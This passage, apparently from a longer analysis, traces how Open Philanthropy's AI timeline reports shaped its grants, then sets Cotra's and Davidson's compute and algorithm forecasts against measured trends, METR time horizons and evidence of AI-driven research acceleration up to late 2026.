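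Cotra suggested that the research might make progress smoother. If developers kept building more capable models without learning to make them useful for jobs like giving advice, someone might solve that problem late, and the models' usefulness would jump. She called this an "unforced sudden takeoff". She was inclined to think a strong version was unlikely, because companies already have good reasons to make their models useful.

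Her argument doesn't depend on a median date of 2050, and she thought some of the benefits would be greatest if AI came soon. The work had become possible only in the previous couple of years, with models like GPT-3. People who disagreed with her about continuity could also support it. Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden leap, was cautiously optimistic about this kind of research compared with most alignment work outside his own institute. He mainly hoped it would draw attention to how little anyone understands about what happens inside a neural network.

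Cotra was writing for herself. She noted that Open Philanthropy was very uncertain about whether to prioritise this work, and that the public discussion would feed into its decision. Later that year, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered up to $1 million over two years for projects on deep learning systems. There were four research directions:

- measuring and forecasting risks
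- techniques for enhancing human feedback
- interpretability, which means working out how a neural network produces its results
- truthful and honest AI

The second is very close to Cotra's proposal. Two staff members, Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, wrote the background on risk and warned that it might not represent the whole organisation's views. They considered it plausible that AI would do the vast majority of productive work more cheaply than people "later this century", which is consistent with almost any of the forecasts. They also limited the request to scenarios in which advanced AI consists of large neural networks.

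Open Philanthropy therefore assumed, for this programme, that the methods of 2021 would last, but not that abilities or dangers would grow gradually. Under the first direction, it asked how risks would develop as systems improved, and about risks that might suddenly appear on a global scale with little time to react.

The grants that followed in April 2022 totalled $16.6 million, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, which revised the total in May 2025. An earlier version, published by Open Philanthropy under the same title, put it at $14.5 million. Good Ventures names 24 recipients but doesn't list the individual sums. Seven recipients worked on human feedback and only two on measuring and forecasting risks, so research on sudden dangers can have been at most a small part of the programme.

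The order of events suggests that Cotra's argument helped shape the request, but the request might have looked much the same without her. GPT-3 had made the research possible, and Christiano had already led a project at OpenAI that used human feedback to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. The link to her timelines report is even weaker, since the reasoning in the request would hold whether transformative AI arrived in 2035 or 2080.

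In early 2025 Open Philanthropy issued a much larger call for proposals, planning to spend about $40 million over five months on technical safety research in 21 areas. Several of these areas involved experiments on how existing language models misbehave. Like the 2021 request, the call depended on lessons from present systems carrying over to later ones.

### Money for better forecasts

Open Philanthropy also paid outside groups to study many of the questions in its own reports.

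| Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | December 2016 | $32,000 |
| AI Impacts | June 2018 | $100,000 |
| MIT, for research on trends in AI and computing | 2020 | $550,688 |
| AI Impacts | November 2020 | $50,000 |
| AI Impacts | June 2022 | $364,893 |
| Epoch AI | June 2022 | $1,960,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | December 2022 | $6.3 million |
| Epoch AI | April 2023 | $6,922,565 |
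| AI Impacts | 2023 | $620,000 |
| Epoch AI | February 2025 | $4,132,488 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | February 2025 | $10,080,000 |

The grants to Epoch AI are the most plausible case of the reports changing what Open Philanthropy funded. Epoch measures quantities that Cotra and Davidson had to estimate, such as the computation used in training and the efficiency of algorithms. Its first general grant, Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)*, funded research on trends in machine learning and forecasts of transformative AI. The following year's grant was more than three times as large, and Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* also covered the economic effects of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy gave Epoch another $188,558 to conduct its own "worldview investigations", the name of the programme that had produced the reports. These four grants total $13.2 million.

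The descriptions of the grants don't mention the reports, and some of the interest in these trends was at least as old as Cotra's draft. The MIT grant, listed in Longterm Wiki's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2020)*, an outside copy of the grants database, paid for data on how much computation machine-learning methods use. Still, Cotra had admitted that some of her inputs were weak, and her employer then paid people to measure them. Some of the results contradicted her assumptions. Epoch, for example, estimated that algorithms had improved much faster than she assumed. Funding these measurements doesn't commit a funder to continuity, because tracking a trend closely also makes it easier to notice a break in it.

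AI Impacts studied continuity directly and received much less grant money. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, April 2020) covers 37 technological trends and reports ten events that each clearly brought more progress at once than another century on the old trend would have. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers mostly chose cases that looked likely to contain jumps, so the results do not show how common such jumps are in technology generally.

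Before that study appeared, Open Philanthropy had given AI Impacts $132,000 in direct grants. The first was *AI Impacts General Support 2016*, which it renewed in 2018. Both grants were for general support, so it is unclear from them how much went to research on discontinuities. This research evidently influenced the report, rather than the reverse, since Cotra cited it when she argued against the lifetime anchor.

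Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)* dates the next grant, for $50,000, to November 2020. Open Philanthropy named Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the reports, as its investigators, so they had a direct part in at least one grant, though it was among the smallest. Later support brought AI Impacts' total to about $1.5 million, including $345,000 for a survey of AI experts that Open Philanthropy lists separately.

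In March 2023, Open Philanthropy also launched the AI Worldviews Contest to find new considerations that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how catastrophic the risks were. The contest's two stated subjects did not include takeoff speed. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries and six winners, who shared $225,000.

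One of the two first prizes went to an essay by Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets weren't expecting advanced AI in the next 30 years. The other went to Quintin Pope for arguing that evolution provides no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in AI's abilities that safety methods can't keep up with. Pope's essay therefore addressed continuity, although the contest hadn't asked about it. The judges didn't endorse everything in the essays, and Schukraft later told a reader that the winners hadn't changed the judges' views very much.

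Schukraft also announced a separate $75,000 prize for the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament that supplied the inputs for Hadshar's median date of about 2090. He called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to "our AI worldview". Open Philanthropy had not specifically funded the tournament, but two months after it ended, Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million for the institute's future research. Its 2025 grant, *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*, brought the institute's total to $16.4 million, more than Epoch's. Open Philanthropy therefore spent heavily on people whose results suggested that it was too worried about AI. It is harder to establish whether it did as much for people who thought it wasn't worried enough, and the grants to Yudkowsky's institute are the obvious place to look.

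### The grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) $500,000 in 2016. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* gives two reasons for not recommending more then. Staff were not convinced that MIRI's approach to safety research was as valuable as other approaches, and they found it hard to judge the technical quality of the work. The 2017 grant was for $3.75 million over three years.

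Open Philanthropy gave MIRI more money in 2019, and in February 2020 it made a two-year grant of $7.7 million, the largest MIRI had received up to then. About $1.5 million of this came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. MIRI (2020) calculated that the new grant and the rest of the 2019 money would provide $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of its expected budget for 2020 and 2021.

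Cotra was then in the middle of her work on biological anchors. If Open Philanthropy's staff already expected transformative AI around 2050, this did not stop the organization from becoming MIRI's main funder. According to Open Philanthropy, a committee set the size of the grant by combining its members' judgments. The grant page doesn't include their individual reasons, so it's impossible to tell how much timelines affected the decision.

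### Yudkowsky's charge

In December 2025, Yudkowsky (2025) asked readers of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* to check a story he had been telling in private. He believed that Open Philanthropy, and much of the closely related effective altruism movement, had wrongly put AGI about 30 years away and the chance that AI would ruin the world below 10%. In his account, these beliefs controlled funding, and their supporters promoted them publicly at the expense of saner ones. He cited Cotra's report as his example for timelines and Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which put the danger at about 5%, as his example for risk.

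Yudkowsky recalled Open Philanthropy staff, whom he didn't name, telling him in person that the two reports represented its view and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to be based on roughly those premises. The 2020 grant to MIRI doesn't contradict his account, because Carlsmith's report came out after that grant.

He also said he would change his mind if someone showed that, before ChatGPT, people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of risk had real power over substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. Tolerance of dissent within the organisation would not count, nor would public statements that AGI had a 10% chance by 2036. He compared making such statements to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship interrupting the call to the lifeboats to announce a 10% chance of sinking within a week.

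The charge concerns dates and danger. Yudkowsky did not claim that a belief in gradual progress had decided any grant.

### Which futures the money was for

A former researcher at CHAI, a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, replied in detail. The researcher agreed that, if one had to attribute beliefs to Open Philanthropy in about 2020, a 30-year median and a 10% risk were about right, but said these beliefs had made little difference to grants for technical research. The researcher argued that people nearly always prefer to act on the possibility that AI comes soon and is dangerous, because they have more influence over what happens in that case.

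The same researcher referred to a similar comment by Buck, who had apparently written another long reply. Buck thought most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money was aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risks than those Yudkowsky described. Many staff thought these shorter-timeline, higher-risk scenarios were easier to influence. Buck cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement as written evidence, but admitted that he had backed up only some of his claims.

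A small calculation, which neither commenter gives, shows how this can work. In 2020, Cotra estimated a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Suppose a grant made now does ten times as much good if transformative AI comes by then as if it comes later. The early case contributes 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 to the grant's expected value, and the late case 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. Nearly two-thirds of the value comes from the early case, although the forecast's median is around 2050. The factor of ten is invented, but the early case contributes more with any factor above about six.

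This is a good answer to the claim that a late median must have led Open Philanthropy to fund the wrong technical research. It is less convincing on how much to spend, because a funder who thinks the danger is probably decades away might reasonably save more money for later, even if all its current grants are meant for the case where AI arrives early. The answer also doesn't cover attempts to persuade the public or governments that AI was coming soon. The former CHAI researcher didn't know how Open Philanthropy treated such proposals, but recalled few that were ready for funding in 2020.

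The two replies differ on what staff believed. Buck thought that many of them had median timelines of less than 30 years and put the risk above 10%. Neither commenter gave a count, and the organisation apparently had no regular survey of staff views. In 2023 a staff member said that its cause-prioritisation team might poll senior colleagues on such questions. Without figures from before and after September 2020, nobody can measure how much Cotra's report changed her colleagues' views.

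Another commenter thought that the report had moved people in the right direction. Many effective altruists had even longer timelines in 2020, and Cotra gave them reasons to put less weight on dates after 2100. Her framework also helped some people reach much earlier dates. Kokotajlo recalled changing each input in her spreadsheet to the value he thought correct and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky answered that if a method can give either 2030 or 2050, people are only using it to decorate an intuition they already have. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure whether the intuitions or the model's results had come first.

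When Buck argued that Open Philanthropy had acted on short timelines, Yudkowsky turned to the research its grants had funded. He thought researchers would tend to write papers that did more harm than good if a funder told them that AI was probably many years off and wouldn't kill everyone, but offered them money just in case. He believed that only ChatGPT had made people take the danger seriously, and that Open Philanthropy's influence after that was strongly negative. He gave no examples of harmful papers. By then they were arguing about whether the research was any good, which evidence about its intended timelines couldn't settle.

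### Deference to the funder

Even if Open Philanthropy focused its grants on the possibility that AI would arrive early, its grantees might have adopted its published views to please it. The former CHAI researcher recalled asking someone at Open Philanthropy for their view on a question. The person declined to answer because they didn't want grantees to fit their opinions too closely to the funder's. The researcher found this frustrating and protested that people at CHAI had strong opinions of their own.

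That is one person's memory of one conversation, but some written evidence shows the same concern. Schukraft asked researchers not to treat the winning essays of 2023 as a guide to the best topics. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* repeats that staff and grantees often disagree.

The 2021 request for proposals is evidence to the contrary. Beckstead and Bergal set out their views on AI risk in it because they thought applicants who understood those views would do more useful work. Open Philanthropy required each applicant to explain how the project would help avoid the failures described in the request, or otherwise reduce the chance of people losing control to AI, and promised to examine the answers critically. This gave applicants who disagreed with its view of the problem a good reason not to say so, even though any funder has to say what it wants and these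 views were about how AI might go wrong rather than when.

The former CHAI researcher accepted that some communities had deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, but thought this was due more to its reputation for careful thinking than to its money. Yudkowsky thought that grantees knew who paid them, and that funders also selected people who already agreed with them. His example was a funder that hires superforecasters and receives a forecast of a 1% chance that AI will win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. If he meant the 2022 tournament, it is a poor example, because Open Philanthropy hadn't specifically funded it and later said the results challenged its own views.

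Davidson's takeoff report came out two months after ChatGPT, but Open Philanthropy probably hadn't held it back until forecasts of fast progress became respectable. Cotra had already published its central argument, with credit to Davidson, in her update of August 2022. The former CHAI researcher hadn't watched the report being written, but noted that worldview investigations usually took more than a year and ended with a long expert review. Davidson's previous report had appeared in June 2021, so he had probably worked on this one for all of 2022. A large organisation would also have struggled to change its policy, revive a suppressed report and polish it in two months.

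Weaker evidence comes from one commenter, who remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or treated as senior advisers on AI. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this private, because they feared others would decide that AI was important to get involved in without also seeing it as dangerous. The commenter couldn't name the speakers or give details, but if the memory is accurate, some people close to Open Philanthropy were more worried about short timelines than its publications suggested.

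Another commenter passed on a rumour that academics had told Open Philanthropy's staff that MIRI's researchers were cranks, and that staff then wanted to keep their distance to protect their credibility. The commenter thought the 2016 grant fitted this story, because Open Philanthropy had considered sums of up to $1.5 million and, in the commenter's account, chose $500,000 partly for the signal it would send. The reasons Open Philanthropy gave the following year were about the research itself, though both explanations could be true. Open Philanthropy can't have wanted very much to keep its distance by 2020, when it was providing most of MIRI's budget.

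The most useful missing evidence is a record of the applications Open Philanthropy rejected. Its grant pages list only the projects it funded, and most of the replies to Yudkowsky are based on memory. If it rejected good proposals because the applicants expected AI too soon, or expected it to arrive in a jump, those rejections would support Yudkowsky's charge far better than any published forecast could.

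## The forecasts compared with events up to December 2026

Anyone can now check several of the numbers in the reports. In 2025 John Crox published a report card on Davidson's takeoff model, using Epoch AI's measurements since 2020. Most of his criticisms also apply to Cotra's report, and in February 2026 Alexander used them in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* to work out where she had gone wrong. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold.

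### Spending, chips, time and algorithms

Both forecasters came close on spending. Cotra expected a $1 billion training run by 2025, a thousand times AlphaStar's budget. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost about $400 million to train. Cotra's figure was 2.5 times higher, a small error for a forecast of a thousandfold rise. Both were also close on the price of computation. Cotra expected it to halve every 2.5 years, which means that a dollar buys 32% more computation each year, and the measured figure is between 35% and 60%.

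Neither of them allowed for longer training runs. A company that trains a model on the same chips for six months instead of three doubles the computation without buying more chips. This omission probably seemed harmless at the time, and it accounts for only part of a fairly small error.

Algorithms were the large error:

| Growth per year | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
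| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 is the forecast for effective compute divided by the forecast for algorithms. The figure 3.6 appears twice by coincidence. The measured growth multiple for effective compute was three times the forecast multiple. Algorithms contributed a factor of 2.3 to this threefold difference, and everything else contributed a factor of 1.3.

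A single yearly figure also obscures the slowdown in Cotra's forecast. She expected budgets to double every six months up to 2025 and about every two years after that, so on her simplified trends effective compute grows about sevenfold a year until 2025 and about 2.5-fold a year afterwards. Her error up to 2025 was therefore smaller than the table suggests, but her error after 2025 will be larger if the measured trend continues.

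### Why the ImageNet evidence misled

Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from the OpenAI study of image classifiers. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012 on a test set called ImageNet, had halved every 16 months, or about a 1.7-fold gain a year. Evidence from other fields gave her some support. On fixed hardware, the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems halved every 13 months from 1996 to 2017, and Christiano thought an older survey of six fields was consistent with halvings every 13 to 36 months.

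She assumed a rate of roughly 1.3-fold, slower than the 1.7-fold in her evidence, and this explains about a third of the shortfall in her forecast for algorithms. The other two-thirds comes from the evidence itself, because 1.7-fold is far below threefold.

The study kept its target fixed at 2012 performance. Reaching that target became an easy task, on which researchers had already found most of the easy savings. According to Alexander, later research showed that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress differs by a factor of ten between easy tasks and hard ones. Frontier companies always work on hard ones. Some improvements also help only in large training runs, as Davidson's reviewer had pointed out about transformers, so a test at 2012 scale would miss most of their value.

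Cotra had invited readers to change the number, but her model gave little indication of how much the results depended on it. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn (2022) objected that her halving times were fixed values and should have been probability distributions that change over time. Her model included no uncertainty about how fast the supply of computation would grow, although it included wide uncertainty about how much AI would require.

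Suppose a forecaster thinks that effective compute is equally likely to grow twofold, 3.6-fold or 10.7-fold a year, and that AI requires twelve orders of magnitude more than was available in 2020. Reaching that level would take 40, 22 or 12 years, respectively. A model that uses only the middle rate leaves out the one-in-three chance of reaching it in the early 2030s. Cotra's distribution gave less than 10% probability to dates as early as the median forecast of February 2026.

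Hobbhahn assumed faster algorithmic progress, with efficiency doubling every 1.3 to 1.6 years, and thought a model would need about a third of the brain's computation, whereas Cotra had assumed ten times the brain's. These and other changes moved the median from 2052 to 2036. Even his aggressive version assumed that algorithmic efficiency would at most double each year, so he was too cautious as well. In December 2023 he moved his median for AGI to 2030 or earlier.

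### Twelve orders of magnitude

GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP, and the middle of Cotra's distribution was roughly 10³⁵. The time needed to cross that distance is

12 / log₁₀(*g*)

where *g* is the yearly growth in effective compute. At 3.6-fold it is about 22 years, which leads to 2042. At 10.7-fold it is about 12 years, which leads to 2032. Correcting algorithms alone would cut the 22 years to 13, and correcting everything except algorithms would cut them only to 18.

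The rate affects the forecast date more than the anchors do. If Cotra's estimate of the requirement is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by less than two years at the slower rate and by about one year at the faster rate. This is partly why Alexander finds that keeping only the anchor based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

The calculation leaves out her ceilings, however. On the medium-horizon anchor, she limited the total improvement in algorithms to a thousandfold. At threefold a year, they would reach that ceiling in just over six years, or by about now. If they then stopped improving, computation alone would have to supply the other nine orders of magnitude, and the crossing would take 16 years. Nobody has reported that algorithms have stopped improving, but a forecaster who uses the measured rate has to decide how to treat the ceiling.

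Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, which adds AI's contribution to research, and got AGI in about 2030. The growth rates alone move the date in the interactive version of the model only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also judged that the AI of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the work of AI research, which lowers the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The 2030 date therefore depends partly on this estimate, which is much less certain than the growth of training runs.

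### The bend in 2024

The inputs grew faster than Cotra expected, but fairly steadily. It is harder to establish whether abilities did the same. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks, have AI models attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time people took. A model's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. This differs from Cotra's horizon length, which concerned how long a model in training must act before it gets a useful signal.

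In the paper that introduced the measure, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster from 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) added longer tasks and estimated the trend again:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
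| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days means growth of about 3.6-fold a year, and one of 89 days means about 17-fold. The trend gets steeper on both sets of tasks, but how much steeper depends on which set is used. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

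The bend coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. Developers used reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem at length before answering, so they perform better when they use more computation on each answer ("test-time compute"). In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, progress speeds up on three of four measures of ability, and two separate straight lines fit those measures best. Reasoning models begin a step above the older models and then improve two to three times as fast.

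Alexander noticed the bend but thought it mattered little. He counts only two bends in the history of AI: the growth of training runs from about 2010, which Cotra already knew about, and this one. He thinks her bet on smooth, measurable progress has mostly proved right, and that Yudkowsky's paradigm shift hasn't come. But he gives Yudkowsky credit for one argument: if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, people would probably have found something faster first, so AI was likely to come before then either way.

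A rebuttal posted on a discussion forum the same month put GPT-5's training compute at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, against 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Progress had sped up anyway, because developers had found another way to use compute to increase ability. The rebuttal argued that this was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, since it altered the relation between training compute and ability that Cotra relied on. A reader answered that test-time compute had provided about two years of progress at almost no cost, but that it soon costs more than hiring people, so it adds little compared with the many orders of magnitude gained from training.

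If the reader's figure is right, this was a discontinuity of about two years on AI Impacts' measure. Davidson called only jumps of more than ten years "substantial". The rebuttal is then right that a new method broke a trend, though Alexander is also right that the break was small. The expert who reviewed Davidson's model also deserves some credit for naming chain of thought as the kind of trick the model couldn't represent, since reasoning models are a trained and much extended form of it.

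Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought there were fairly good arguments for a burst of progress in 2025, with time horizons reaching eight hours by August. Developers greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, but he saw no very large jumps. He estimated doubling times of 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, which looks more like gradual acceleration than a single abrupt change. He also counted GPT-5 among training runs much bigger than GPT-4, which conflicts with the rebuttal's estimate, and OpenAI's secrecy makes it hard to tell which is right.

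The scale may exaggerate the apparent acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models crossed this easier stretch between GPT-4, at under 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour in early 2025, just when the trend seemed to accelerate. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.5 reached more than five hours nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Fithian finds nothing unusual on that part of the scale.

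By 2026, models were approaching the longest time horizons that METR's tasks could measure reliably. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and in March she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks then in use, so a sudden jump in that range would be hard to distinguish from noise. The speed of the trend is more certain than its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either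 direction.

### AI research speeds up

Davidson's model added research feedback, and by late 2026 there was direct evidence of it at one company, Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there, from August to October, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative.

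*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, measured by an index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

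A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Let training compute add *c* to the logarithm of effective compute each year and let algorithms add *a*. If algorithms alone are to double the total, their contribution must rise from *a* to 2*a* + *c*, which multiplies it by

2 + *c*/*a*

With Epoch AI's growth rates, this is about 3.2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. She assumes that researchers' labour and experimental compute matter equally, so research speed rises with the square root of labour, and tripling the speed would take nine times the labour. Because each improvement is harder to find than the last, she puts the present effect at roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff estimate about twelvefold for themselves.

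Those steps multiply the uncertainty in METR's estimate. If AI's contribution is nearer 1.3 than 2, the tenfold figure becomes much smaller. Self-reports and counts of code are both weak support. Thomas Kwa of METR infers from the growth in Anthropic's code output that its researchers have sped up considerably, because work other than coding would otherwise have limited the output. One reader replied that people now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

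Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their AI Futures Model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at less than 4%.

A surprise of this kind doesn't have to be a jump. METR rejects the idea that the data show only a jump, but a jump followed by faster growth would fit. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, with a step at Mythos, Anthropic's larger class of model, and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards. The graph has too few models and too much redacted to distinguish this pattern from a smooth acceleration.

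### Why growth gives little warning

Even a large acceleration in AI research may take a long time to affect economic output, because AI has improved unevenly. Reinforcement learning has brought gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers find it harder to use on tasks where nobody can clearly define success or quickly confirm it, such as choosing a new research direction.

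Growth figures are also hard to interpret while companies are investing heavily in AI, because building data centres adds to output whether or not the AI they run ever does useful work. Output per hour is a better sign of what AI contributes.

AI can perform much better on tests than in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time is 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's.

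This makes growth a poor warning sign, much as Kokotajlo argued in 2020. If world output were to double during 2031, a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would require it to double first between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030. Growth, normally about 3% a year, would have to speed up almost immediately. So if the shortest forecasts are right and the economy changes quickly once it responds, the takeoff will count as fast under his definition, even though researchers will have watched the time-horizon trend climb for years.

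AI companies' revenue shows change sooner than economic growth figures do. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. The combined rate will stay high only if Anthropic can keep growing roughly that fast once it brings in most of the revenue. Even $100 billion a year in combined revenue would be only about 0.1% of world output, and it could grow tenfold before most economists saw anything unusual in the growth figures.

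### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The METR report led several forecasters to revise their forecasts sharply. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to make human AI researchers unnecessary in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

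Other forecasts are later. In February 2026 Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that current views ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that only people who think present methods will fail expect later dates. Naam argues that the extrapolations behind the earliest forecasts greatly overstate the length of research tasks AI can complete in practice, and that the gap between the extrapolations and practice is widening.

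Much of the disagreement is about whether gains on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to work that needs judgment. METR's researchers added tasks that need judgment in November. Their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI for METR to use. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful.
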